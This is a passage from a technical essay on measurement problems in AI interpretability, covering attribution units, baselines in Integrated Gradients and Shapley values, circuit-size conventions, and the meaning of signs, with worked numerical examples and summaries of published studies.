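Probability also can't fall below zero, which limits how large a negative effect it can show. In a second experiment, Zhang and Nanda studied how the smaller GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, pushes the model away from the correct name. After the corruption, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The head's effect was −0.022, which was less than the two standard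 deviations they required for a head to stand out. The head did stand out when they measured the logit difference, which has no such floor.

The same issue affects Shapley values. Suppose two features add 4 and 2 to a logit difference that starts at 0. Their Shapley values are 4 and 2 for the logit difference, but 0.299 and 0.198 for the probability, because each feature raises the probability less when it is added second. The first feature contributes twice as much as the second to the logit difference but only about 1.5 times as much to the probability, so no constant converts one set of values into the other.

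### Measures with no conversion rate

A formula connects logits and probabilities, but none connects probe accuracy, SAE activations and patching effects. Suppose a model stores whether a sentence is positive (+1) or negative (−1) in two places, h1 and h2, and computes its output logit as 3·h1. A probe on either place is 100% accurate. Patching h1 with its value from a negative sentence lowers a positive sentence's logit by 6, while patching h2 has no effect. Patching effects therefore can't be calculated from probe accuracy, since the same accuracy can go with different effects.

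An SAE activation has a different problem, because its size depends on the length of the feature's direction. Multiplying a feature's value by ten and dividing the length of its direction by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Fixing the length of every direction at 1 removes this freedom and puts the value in the units of that layer's activations. Two features with equal values may still affect the model's output differently, because later layers may amplify one and make no use of the other.

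A researcher can measure how much a feature affects a logit by ablating it, but this is a separate measurement from the feature's activation, and the result applies to that feature on the inputs tested. If ablating a feature with activation 8 lowers a logit by 2, ablating another feature with activation 8 may not have the same effect.

Even two patching effects may lack a common unit. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers can measure a patch's effect on an SAE feature or on a probe's direction instead of on the output. If one patch raises a feature's activation by 2 and another raises a logit difference by 2, the matching numbers don't mean that the effects are the same size.

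### Which comparisons a scale permits

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much the numbers can be changed without changing what they mean. Lengths, for example, are equally legitimate in inches and centimetres. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains, Stevens argued that researchers should use only statistics that remain valid when one legitimate version of a scale is swapped for another.

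| Scale type | Changes that preserve the meaning | What one can compare | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Same or different | Index number of an SAE feature |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | More or less | Position in a list of features |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Sizes of differences | Temperature in Celsius |
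| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Ratios, such as "twice as much" | Length, or a contribution in dollars |

Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are usually on a ratio scale, because their scores are shares of a change in output, or estimates of one, and a score of zero means no contribution. This holds even if the output is only on an interval scale. For example, switching a temperature model's output from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every Shapley value by 1.8, while the added 32 degrees cancel. If humidity contributed twice as much as wind in Celsius, it still does in Fahrenheit.

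That statement is about contributions to one particular output. "Humidity is twice as important as wind" is a broader claim, and it doesn't hold if the probability is as suitable an output to explain as the logit, because the ratio between the contributions can differ between the two, as the Shapley values of 4 and 2 showed.

A gradient is harder to classify because each entry has its own unit. Slopes for thickness are on a ratio scale when compared across machine parts, so −10 dollars per centimetre is twice −5 dollars per centimetre. But the slopes for thickness and weight can't be compared even on an ordinal scale. Units can also affect rank correlation, even though it ignores the size of scores. On a table of personal data, the rank correlation between the plain gradient and Shapley values can change when someone records age in months instead of years, unless researchers standardise the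 columns first. Such a change of unit can alter the size and rank of the gradient's entries, but not their signs.

Probe accuracy is the proportion of correct answers, so 90% means twice as many correct answers as 45%. As a measure of how decodable a property is, however, accuracy is at best ordinal. For a property with two equally common values, guessing already gives 50%, and a rise from 50% to 60% is not necessarily the same gain in decodability as a rise from 90% to 100%. A different kind of probe may even rank a model's layers differently.

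Not all statisticians accept Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its users have not answered the original criticisms and ignore decades of work in data analysis. For attributions, the scheme seems most useful as a check on conclusions rather than a rule about which calculations to allow. Averaging gradients is harmless, but a conclusion that changes when the units change from millimetres to centimetres isn't about the model.

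Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI evaluation lacks such checks and describes it as full of "largely incommensurable practices and incomparable results". Perrier also proposes requiring that numbers represent a relation people can observe. For example, anyone can test whether removing one feature lowers the price more than removing another, but no one can test whether a feature is "more important" until someone specifies what importance means.

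### Dividing by the maximum or the sum

Researchers often rescale scores before comparing methods, usually by dividing each method's scores by their largest absolute value or by the sum of their absolute values.

| Scores for weight and thickness | Raw | Divided by the largest | Divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, thickness in millimetres | (5, −1) | (1, −0.20) | (0.83, −0.17) |
| Gradient, thickness in centimetres | (5, −10) | (0.50, −1) | (0.33, −0.67) |
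| Gradient times input | (5, −2) | (1, −0.40) | (0.71, −0.29) |
| Integrated Gradients | (4, −3) | (1, −0.75) | (0.57, −0.43) |

The rescaled scores all lie between −1 and 1 and have no units. But the gradient still gives weight a score of either 0.83 or 0.33, depending on the unit used to measure thickness. This is because the division only removes a unit that all the entries share, and the gradient's entries have different units.

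Rescaling works if two lists differ only by a constant factor. For example, Shapley values in dollars and in euros become identical when each list is divided by its sum. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are both already in dollars, so rescaling has no unit difference to remove, and the gap between 0.71 and 0.57 comes from the interaction term. A shared unit is therefore necessary but not sufficient for comparing values. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that both methods equal exact Shapley values for any linear model with a zero baseline, so the gap disappears in that case.

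Rescaling also discards information that a reader may need. For example, contributions of 4 and −3 dollars give the same rescaled scores as contributions of 4 and −3 cents. Dividing by the largest score gives every method a top score of 1, so matching top scores are not evidence that two methods agree. Dividing by the sum makes the average score smaller as the number of features grows. A score of 0.1 is below average in a table with seven columns but twenty times the average in a text of 200 words.

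Some divisors give the resulting score a clear meaning. Zhang and Nanda divide each effect on the logit difference by the gap between the uncorrupted and corrupted runs, so a score of 0.5 means that a patch restored half of what the corruption removed. These scores can be compared between components on the same prompt. Across prompts, equal scores can correspond to different raw effects, since half of a gap of 8 logits is 4 logits and half of a gap of 1 is 0.5.

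### Pixels, regions, heads and edges

"Unit" can also mean the thing that gets a score. One method may score pixels while another scores regions of an image, or one may score attention heads while another scores the connections between them. The scores can therefore describe different things even when they are all in logits.

A map that scores pixels and a map that scores regions can highlight different parts of an image even when all the scores are correct. For example, a function might return the larger of two pixel values, both of which are 1. Setting either pixel to zero doesn't change the output, because the other is still 1, so each pixel scores 0. Setting both to zero lowers the output by 1, so the region that contains them scores 1. Ancona and colleagues show this effect on a photograph by covering parts of it with grey squares of various sizes. Only the larger squares produce a map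 that concentrates on the main subject.

The same happens inside a model. Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL at once and compared the result with the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect of joint patching was 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as the peak of the sums. A window of layers is a different unit from a layer, and its score does not say how much any one layer matters. (Whether scores for parts should add up to a score for the whole is a question of aggregation.)

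Circuits raise the problem for size as well as for scores. A circuit is more informative if it is small, but one researcher may count heads, another edges and a third neurons. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, convert all of these into a weighted edge count:

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|, summed over all edges (u, v) in the circuit C

Here u and v are parts of the model, such as attention heads, N_u is the set of neurons in u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. Each edge counts as the fraction of its source's neurons that the circuit includes. Mueller and colleagues then divide the total by the number of edges in the full model.

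Suppose a model has three parts, P, Q and R, with four neurons each. P feeds Q, R and the final output, Q feeds R and the final output, and R feeds only the final output, so there are six edges. Three researchers each propose a circuit that runs through P and R.

| What the circuit includes | Weighted edge count | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| The edges from P to R and from R to the output | 1 + 1 = 2 | 33% |
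| The whole of P and R | 3 + 1 = 4 | 67% |
| One neuron of P and two of R | 3·¼ + 1·½ = 1.25 | 21% |

The second circuit has twice as many edges as the first, because including all of P adds all three of its outgoing edges. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is why circuits made of whole parts did poorly in their benchmark.

The count assumes that including a part is equivalent to including all its outgoing edges, and that each neuron accounts for an equal share of every edge. Neither assumption has to be true of the mechanism. If one neuron of P carries the entire signal, a circuit with that neuron and a circuit with one of the idle neurons have the same size, although only the first can perform the task. Comparing 21% with 33% is therefore a fair comparison of size under the stated convention, but it doesn't show that the third circuit contains less of the mechanism than the first.

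Researchers can at least check whether a conversion preserves what a circuit does. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted circuits made of whole parts into sets of edges. They kept every outgoing edge of each included part, because copying only the edges listed in a circuit's description could leave out contributions that the original circuit kept. They used only circuits whose outputs stayed the same after the conversion. For one task they left the circuit as eight attention heads, while their other circuits range from 24 to 963 edges. They compared circuits only within a task and at equal size, so they did not have to decide how many edges to count for each head.

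## Baselines and the meaning of an absent feature

Most attribution methods compare a model's output with what it would have been if a feature were absent. But a network that takes weight and thickness as inputs can't run on weight alone, so some value has to replace the missing one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that people assign blame the same way, by comparing what happened with a case where the suspected cause is absent. To make this comparison for a model, someone has to choose which value represents the feature's absence.

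### The baseline in Integrated Gradients

For a function F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average slope, and the factor in front is how far the feature moves. Completeness is the property that the scores add up to the difference in output:

Σ IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and advise users to check the total. This check can detect estimation error but not a badly chosen baseline, because exact scores satisfy completeness for every baseline.

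In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 − 2·x2 + x1·x2 at (1, 2), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 4) changes the line to the points (α, 4 − 2α). The slope for x1 is now 7 − 2α, which averages 6, and x1 still moves by 1, so its score is 6. The slope for x2 still averages −1.5, but x2 now moves by −2, so its score is +3.

| Baseline | Output there | Scores | Sum | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
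| (0, 0) | 0 | (4, −3) | 1 | Why is the output 1 and not 0? |
| (0, 4) | −8 | (6, +3) | 9 | Why is the output 1 and not −8? |
| (0, 2) | −4 | (5, 0) | 5 | Why is the output 1 and not −4? |

Suppose the model f gives the price of a machine part, and thicker parts get a lower price. A thickness of 2 millimetres then lowers the price by 3 dollars relative to a baseline of 0 millimetres, but raises it by 3 dollars relative to a baseline of 4 millimetres. If the baseline is also 2 millimetres, thickness scores 0.

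The score for weight also changes, from 4 to 6, although the baseline weight is 0 in both cases. Because of the interaction term, each gram adds more to the price of a thicker part, and the new baseline raises the average thickness along the line from 1 to 3 millimetres. Changing the baseline value of one feature can therefore change the score of another.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". The example supports this, but it also shows that the meaning depends on the baseline. A score of −3 is one feature's share of the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, so changing the baseline changes which difference is being divided.

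### Black images, zero vectors and other defaults

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the model's output is close to zero, so that users can read the scores as shares of the output itself. They suggest a black image for image classifiers and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model). The zero vector isn't a valid input for a text model, but they defend it on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

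They also explain why a baseline needs more than an output near zero. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the model's score for "elephant" is zero. With that photograph as the baseline, the scores for an elephant picture could include artefacts of the altered microscope. The baseline should therefore also contain no signal. An image of random noise would qualify as well as a black one. They prefer black because it may give cleaner pictures of edges, a reason that has little to do with what the model computes.

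Some models don't give a neutral output for a black image. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) fed a black image to DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects and names them, and it still produced boxes and class scores. They still defend the all-zero input as the natural reference for pixels. With that baseline, attribution scores for such a model explain how its output differs from its output for a black image, so users can't read them as shares of the output itself.

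Other methods have baselines that users may never see.

| Method | What usually stands for an absent feature |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Zero, built into the formula |
| Integrated Gradients, images | Black pixels |
| Integrated Gradients, text | A vector of zeros |
| LIME, images | A flat colour, such as grey or the average of neighbouring pixels |
| LIME, text | A word count of zero |
| KernelSHAP | Values taken from other cases in the data |

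Two methods run on the same photograph with these defaults can therefore measure different things, one relative to black pixels and the other relative to grey ones. Researchers who ablate a model's internal components must similarly choose whether to replace a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input.

A hidden baseline can also change without anyone noticing. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) credit Kindermans and colleagues (2019) with showing that some attribution methods give different results after a constant shift in the input data. Suppose a new gauge reads every thickness 4 millimetres too low, and an engineer adjusts the price model so that every prediction stays the same. The part that measured 2 now measures −2. The gradient is still (5, −1), but gradient times input changes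 from (5, −2) to (5, +2), and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changes from (4, −3) to (6, +3).

These are the scores for the baseline (0, 4), because a reading of zero on the new gauge means 4 millimetres. The same happens with images if pixel values run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, because zero then means white instead of black. Converting the baseline to the new scale, as one would convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, restores the original Integrated Gradients scores, but gradient times input has no baseline setting to convert.

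Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, summarise a 2020 argument by Pascal Sturmfels and colleagues about the choice of image baselines. A baseline should represent missing information, and a black image can do this badly. Regions that are already black differ little from the baseline, so they get low scores even if they matter. A classifier might recognise a penguin partly by its black back, for example, but those pixels would score close to zero. Any constant colour has this problem for regions of that colour. The same happened to thickness with the baseline (0, 2).

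### The value function in Shapley values

Shapley values need a stand-in for every possible combination of absent features. With n features, the score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S of features that exclude i

The factorial factor is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The value function v gives the output when only the features in a set are known. Shapley values are unique only for a given v, and there are three common choices of v.

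| Value function | Where the values of absent features come from |
|---|---|
| Single baseline | One fixed reference input |
| Interventional (or marginal) | The data as a whole, whatever the known features are |
| Conditional (or observational) | Only those cases in which the known features have the values they have here |

The interventional version is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where x_S are the known values and the other features follow their usual distribution. The conditional version is v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree when the features are independent and generally give different Shapley values otherwise.

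The difference is largest when one feature duplicates another. Take the model f(x1, x2) = x1, and suppose x2 equals x1 throughout the data. Both features have a mean of 0 and equal 1 in the case to be explained.

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x2 alone is known. The interventional version draws x1 from the whole dataset, where it averages 0. The conditional version draws x1 only from cases where x2 is 1, and x1 is always 1 in those cases. Under the interventional version, x1 contributes 1 in either order and x2 contributes nothing, which gives (1, 0). Under the conditional version, the feature added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, which gives (½, ½) when averaged over the two orders.

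Calling a method "interventional" doesn't fully specify it either. Suppose f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, the two features are either both 0 or both 1, equally often, and the input is (1, 1). *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, by Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi, uses this case to distinguish two ways of drawing the absent features. If absent features come from the same row of data, the average output is 0.5 and the scores are (0.25, 0.25). If each comes from a different row, the average output is 0.25 and the scores are (0.375, 0.375).

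### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which turns the calculation into the interventional version. For the duplicated feature, their definition gives (½, ½), while the approximation gives (1, 0).

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the approximation is itself the right quantity, and they warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version. Their causal argument distinguishes a property of an object in the world from the number entered into the model. The properties may influence one another in unknown ways, but changing the number in one field doesn't change the number in another. To find out what an input does, one therefore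 sets it to its value and leaves the other inputs at their usual distribution, which gives the interventional value function. The argument needs no causal knowledge except that the inputs cause the output.

Their experiments add little. In one, they picked four of the 561 features in a dataset of smartphone movement recordings and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, repeating this 1,000 times. They took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean, and compared both versions' scores with that standard. But for a linear model, the interventional version computes exactly this formula, so the experiment measures how far conditional scores differ from interventional ones and can't show which are right.

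Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional version because it gives credit to features that the model never uses. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available features. The conditional version also gave scores to the other seven. If a lender had excluded a sensitive feature from its model, an auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that the model still used it.

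They also found an estimation problem. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives all ten features equal scores, regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. One remedy is to average over patients with similar measurements, but the scores then depend on how similar the measurements must be.

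The two papers disagree about a simpler case. Let f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. Feature x1 is 2 in 90% of cases, and x2 is 2 in half of them. At the input (2, 2), both the interventional and the conditional versions give x1 a score of 0.1 and x2 a score of 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi see a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the two features identically. Janzing and colleagues reply that the scores explain why the output is above average, and x2 is further above its own average. Janzing and colleagues seem right, because the baseline is the average, which differs between the two features.

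*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application, and gives an example for each side. The first concerns rejected loan applicants. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by one version or the other, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the log-odds of a logistic regression are linear in the features, so a feature's interventional score is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average.

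Their second example has a more independent standard. They took measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores, because the conditional version passes some credit to genes that the Lasso dropped. Switching to an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, gave interventional scores a similar improvement. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

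Chen and colleagues also see a use for the behaviour that worries Sundararajan and Najmi. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from data on 25,535 people, without including body mass index as an input. The conditional version still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. They suggest this could reveal when a model uses permitted features as a substitute for a forbidden one. An auditor needs the interventional version to find out whether the model uses a feature directly, and the conditional version to find out whether the feature's value predicts the output.

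Each version has a weakness that follows from its definition. When x2 is a copy of x1, a second model, g(x1, x2) = 11·x1 − 10·x2, gives the same output as f. The conditional version gives both models (½, ½), so it can't distinguish a model that ignores x2 from one that relies on it heavily. The interventional version distinguishes them, giving f (1, 0) and g (11, −10), but only by testing combinations that never occur in the data, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The difference never affects a prediction if the two features are always equal, but it matters a great deal if the sensor for x2 could fail and send a zero, because at x1 = 1 f would then output 1 and g would output 11.

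Both (1, 0) and (½, ½) are correct. Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about what a model relies on. But for a complex model, the interventional version also depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Koenen and Wright tested how much of the disagreement between methods comes from baselines. They simulated data in which 12 independent features each make a separate contribution to the outcome, so the true contributions are known. They trained neural networks on the data, repeating each setting 200 times, and correlated each method's scores for a feature with that feature's true contributions over 1,000 test cases. They also varied how they scaled the inputs, which changes what a baseline of zero means.

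When Koenen and Wright centred every numerical feature on zero, most methods that aim to divide the output among the features correlated strongly with the true contributions, although gradient times input did worse when effects were non-linear. Without centring, methods with a zero baseline did worse as the effects became more complex, but using each feature's mean as the baseline largely fixed this. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did badly throughout, as expected of methods that measure slopes. Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement is "mainly caused by different baselines".

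This is convincing for data like theirs. When contributions add up, changing the baseline adds the same constant to a feature's score in every case. Adding a constant doesn't affect correlation, so two methods that differ only in this way correlate perfectly, but they can still rank the features of a single case differently. When features interact, the shift may not be constant. In the running example, with a baseline of (0, b), the score for weight is x1·(3 + (x2 + b)/2), so moving b from 0 to 4 adds 2·x1, which differs from part to part. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they left out interactions and correlated features, the two sources of disagreement that *GRANITE* emphasises.

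The networks explained about 92% of the variance in the data when effects were linear, but only 57% to 60% when effects jumped at certain values. A low correlation in the second case may be partly because the network had not learned the true contributions. Even a perfect explanation of such a network would not match them.

In another of their simulations, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and each method was judged on how well the size of its scores identified those 10. For linear effects, the plain gradient was almost perfect, while methods with a single baseline did noticeably worse. A feature whose value is close to its baseline gets a score near zero, however much the model depends on it in general. Methods that averaged over many baselines were the most reliable overall.

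Schlegel and Hänsch kept the method fixed and varied only what it puts in place of a removed patch. They trained a network to mark flooded areas in satellite radar images, using about 450 labelled images from eleven floods. To score a patch, they replaced it and measured how much the predicted probability of water fell in the rest of the area the network had marked as water. They tried five replacements and ran a deletion test for each on 44 images, removing the highest-scoring regions first and tracking the overlap between predicted and labelled water. A fast early fall in overlap gives a smaller area under the curve and suggests that the network relies on the high-scoring regions.

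| Replacement for a patch | What scored highest | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value in the image | Mostly dry land | Slow fall, area typically above 0.7 |
| Average value of dry land | Water in some groups of images, dry land in others | Fast fall where water scored highest, otherwise an area of about 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Random value typical of the surroundings | Much the same as for the average | Much the same |
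| Patch from another image | Much the same as for the average | Much the same |
| The patch's own pixels, shuffled | Boundaries between water and land | Area near 0.7 in two groups, near 0.3 in three |

The maps contradict one another because some replacements resemble water and others resemble dry land. Water appears dark on radar, so the lowest value in an image resembles water. Covering dry land with that value creates something like a false lake and changes the prediction, which makes dry land look important. Covering water with the average value of dry land makes it resemble land, so water looks important instead. The random values and borrowed patches gave similar maps because most of the dataset is dry land, and they might not in a dataset with more water.

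Schlegel and Hänsch compared the maps by eye and by plotting scores against the distance from the water's edge, but they didn't measure how often the maps disagree. They also sorted the images into five groups by seven properties, four of which came from the maps made with the dry-land average, so some of the variation between groups for that replacement results from the sorting itself. The contrast between the lowest value and the other replacements doesn't depend on the grouping, because the lowest value favoured dry land in all five groups.

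### Does stating the baseline solve the problem?

Cui and Fan compare attribution to speed, which also depends on a reference point, to argue that an attribution without a baseline is meaningless. The comparison also suggests a defence of attributions that change with the baseline, since depending on a reference point doesn't make speed measurements unreliable. The scores (4, −3) and (6, +3) can differ without contradicting each other, just as a passenger's speed relative to the train differs from their speed relative to the ground.

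The defence works well when someone has a particular comparison in mind. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan with a baseline that has the same age as the applicant and matches any other features the applicant can't change. Those features then score zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. In climate research, Antonios Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) recommend choosing the baseline to fit the scientific question, since different baselines reveal different aspects of what a model has learned.

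Anyone who knows a train's speed can add it to a speed measured relative to the train to get the speed relative to the ground. Attributions can be converted between baselines this way only if the model's features don't interact. Otherwise, someone has to run the method again with the new baseline, so a reader who has only the published scores can't convert them.

Stating a baseline also doesn't tell the reader what it represents to the model. "We replaced each patch with the lowest value in the image" is a complete description, and the resulting scores correctly measure the effect of giving a patch that value. They don't measure how much the network relies on the information in the patch, because the replacement adds false information as well as removing real information. Stating the baseline therefore justifies the numbers but not their usual label, "importance".

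Analysts can also choose a baseline because it gives the answer they want. In the running example, with a baseline of (0, b), the score for thickness is 1.5·(b − 2). By changing b, an analyst can give thickness any score, positive or negative, while still reporting the baseline honestly. Koenen and Wright warn that people could use baselines to favour particular features. Disclosing the baseline offers some protection only if the analyst chose it before seeing the scores, or reports scores for several baselines.

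When no baseline is clearly right, a common solution is to average the scores over many baselines. The averaged scores correctly explain how the output differs from the average baseline output, but they can hide effects that cancel out. In our example, the average baseline output is −4, and averaging (4, −3) and (6, +3) gives (5, 0). Thickness appears not to matter, although it lowers the price by 3 dollars in one comparison and raises it by 3 dollars in the other.

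A practical way to compare methods is to run both with the same baseline. In the running example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give (6, +3) with the baseline (0, 4). If two methods still differ, the difference must come from something else, such as the path. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients moves both inputs together, so x1 is always the smaller one and gets the full score of 1. Shapley values switch on one input at a time, and the output rises only once both are on, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

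## Signs and aggregation

In the machine-part example, thickness lowers the price relative to a baseline of 0 millimetres but raises it relative to a baseline of 4 millimetres. The sign of a score therefore depends on the specification, just as its size does. Two methods may also give a feature opposite signs because they define a positive score differently. Most published scores are sums or averages of many smaller scores, so whether positive and negative parts cancel depends on the rule for combining them.

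### What a plus sign can mean

| Meaning of a plus sign | Scores that use it this way |
|---|---|
| Raising the feature slightly would raise the output | Gradient, SmoothGrad |
| The feature's value raised the output relative to a baseline | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and, approximately, gradient times input |
| The feature favours one answer over a named alternative | Any signed score for the difference between two logits |

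These meanings can conflict. At (−1, 2), the running example f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 − 2·x2 + x1·x2 has a slope of 5 for x1, so raising x1 would raise the output. But Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives x1 a score of −4, because x1 is below its baseline and this makes the output lower. (No machine part weighs −1 gram, so f is simply a function here.)

The signs can also differ when the input is above its baseline. For example, g(x) = x·(3 − x) is 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give x a score of +2 at x = 2. The slope there is −1, so raising x further would lower the output despite its positive score.

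*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately rich classes of model, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The paper recommends defining the task and then evaluating the model repeatedly, for example by raising a feature's value to see whether the output rises.

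A sign also depends on whether a higher output is better or worse. Some researchers attribute a model's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, instead of the probability of the correct answer. A word that helps the model then gets a minus sign because it lowers the loss.

### Changing the contrast answer

Explanations often answer "why this rather than that?", even if nobody mentions the alternative. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty". Thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

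*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applies contrastive explanation to language models, comparing a target (the answer to explain) with a foil (the named alternative). For linear methods, a word's contrastive score is its score for the target minus its score for the foil. Suppose the word "river" in a prompt adds 2 to the logit of "bank", adds 3 to the logit of "shore" and subtracts 1 from the logit of "chair". With "bank" as the target, the contrastive score of "river" is −1 if the foil is "shore" and 3 if the foil is "chair".

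| Question | Score of "river" |
|---|---|
| Why "bank"? | +2 |
| Why "bank" rather than "chair"? | 2 − (−1) = +3 |
| Why "bank" rather than "shore"? | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Why "shore" rather than "bank"? | 3 − 2 = +1 |

All four scores are correct. Swapping the target and the foil reverses the sign of every word's score. Choosing a different foil may reverse some signs but not others. A word that raises both logits equally scores zero.

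*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models' mistakes using contrastive scores from a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards from the output through each layer. In one case, a prompt forbade commas, but the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote one anyway. With the comma as the target and "and" as the foil, a negative score for the instruction about commas means that it pushed the model towards "and", the right answer. The instruction's score was clearly negative in the larger Qwen3-4B, but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

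They also found that total scores became more negative as models grew, and they read this as evidence that larger models attend better to the task. This finding is partly near-automatic, because LRP scores add up at least roughly to the logit difference, so a model that favours the wrong answer less tends to have a lower total whatever the reason. The more informative result is that words in the instructions went from non-negative scores in the smallest model to clearly negative ones in the larger models.

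Contrastive scores also require a suitable alternative, or foil. Tan and colleagues accepted a foil only if substituting it put the model back on a correct path, and they required a clear preference for the wrong answer. Depending on the benchmark, only 17% to 41% of failures yielded a usable pair.

### Scores without a sign, and scores with an arbitrary one

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) computes a contrastive score by taking the gradient of the difference between two outputs, the target and the foil, and measuring its length, which is never negative. Swapping the target and the foil reverses the gradient but leaves its length unchanged. The score can therefore show that a word matters to the choice between the two outputs, but not which one it favours.

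Attention weights are never negative. In the review "not good", a model may give "not" a large weight whether the word raises or lowers the logit for "positive", because the weight measures only how much of the word's information a layer takes in.

The activations of a standard SAE are also zero or positive, which affects what counts as a feature. *AbsTopK* (2025) notes that many concepts have two opposite ends, such as male and female. An SAE that allowed negative activations could represent both ends with one feature, at +5 for one and −5 for the other. A standard SAE needs two features, with values (5, 0) for one end and (0, 5) for the other, or it loses one end. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this splitting as a common workaround. Two dictionaries can therefore represent the same information with different numbers of features.

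*AbsTopK* proposes keeping the activations with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. It is unclear whether this improves an SAE. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that it made reconstruction worse than the standard version on a small language model and an image model. This contradicts earlier results, and the paper suggests that differences in training may be responsible. In either design, the sign shows which end of a concept is present, but not whether the feature raises or lowers an output.

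The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which data vary most by choosing the unit vector w that maximises wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix. Replacing w with −w leaves this quantity unchanged, so both are solutions and the software has to pick one. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026) lists the rules that three common programs use to pick the sign, and these rules can be applied to the direction (0.6, −0.64, 0.48).

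| Software | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stata | The entries have a positive sum | (0.6, −0.64, 0.48) |
| Matlab | The entry with the largest absolute value is positive | (−0.6, 0.64, −0.48) |
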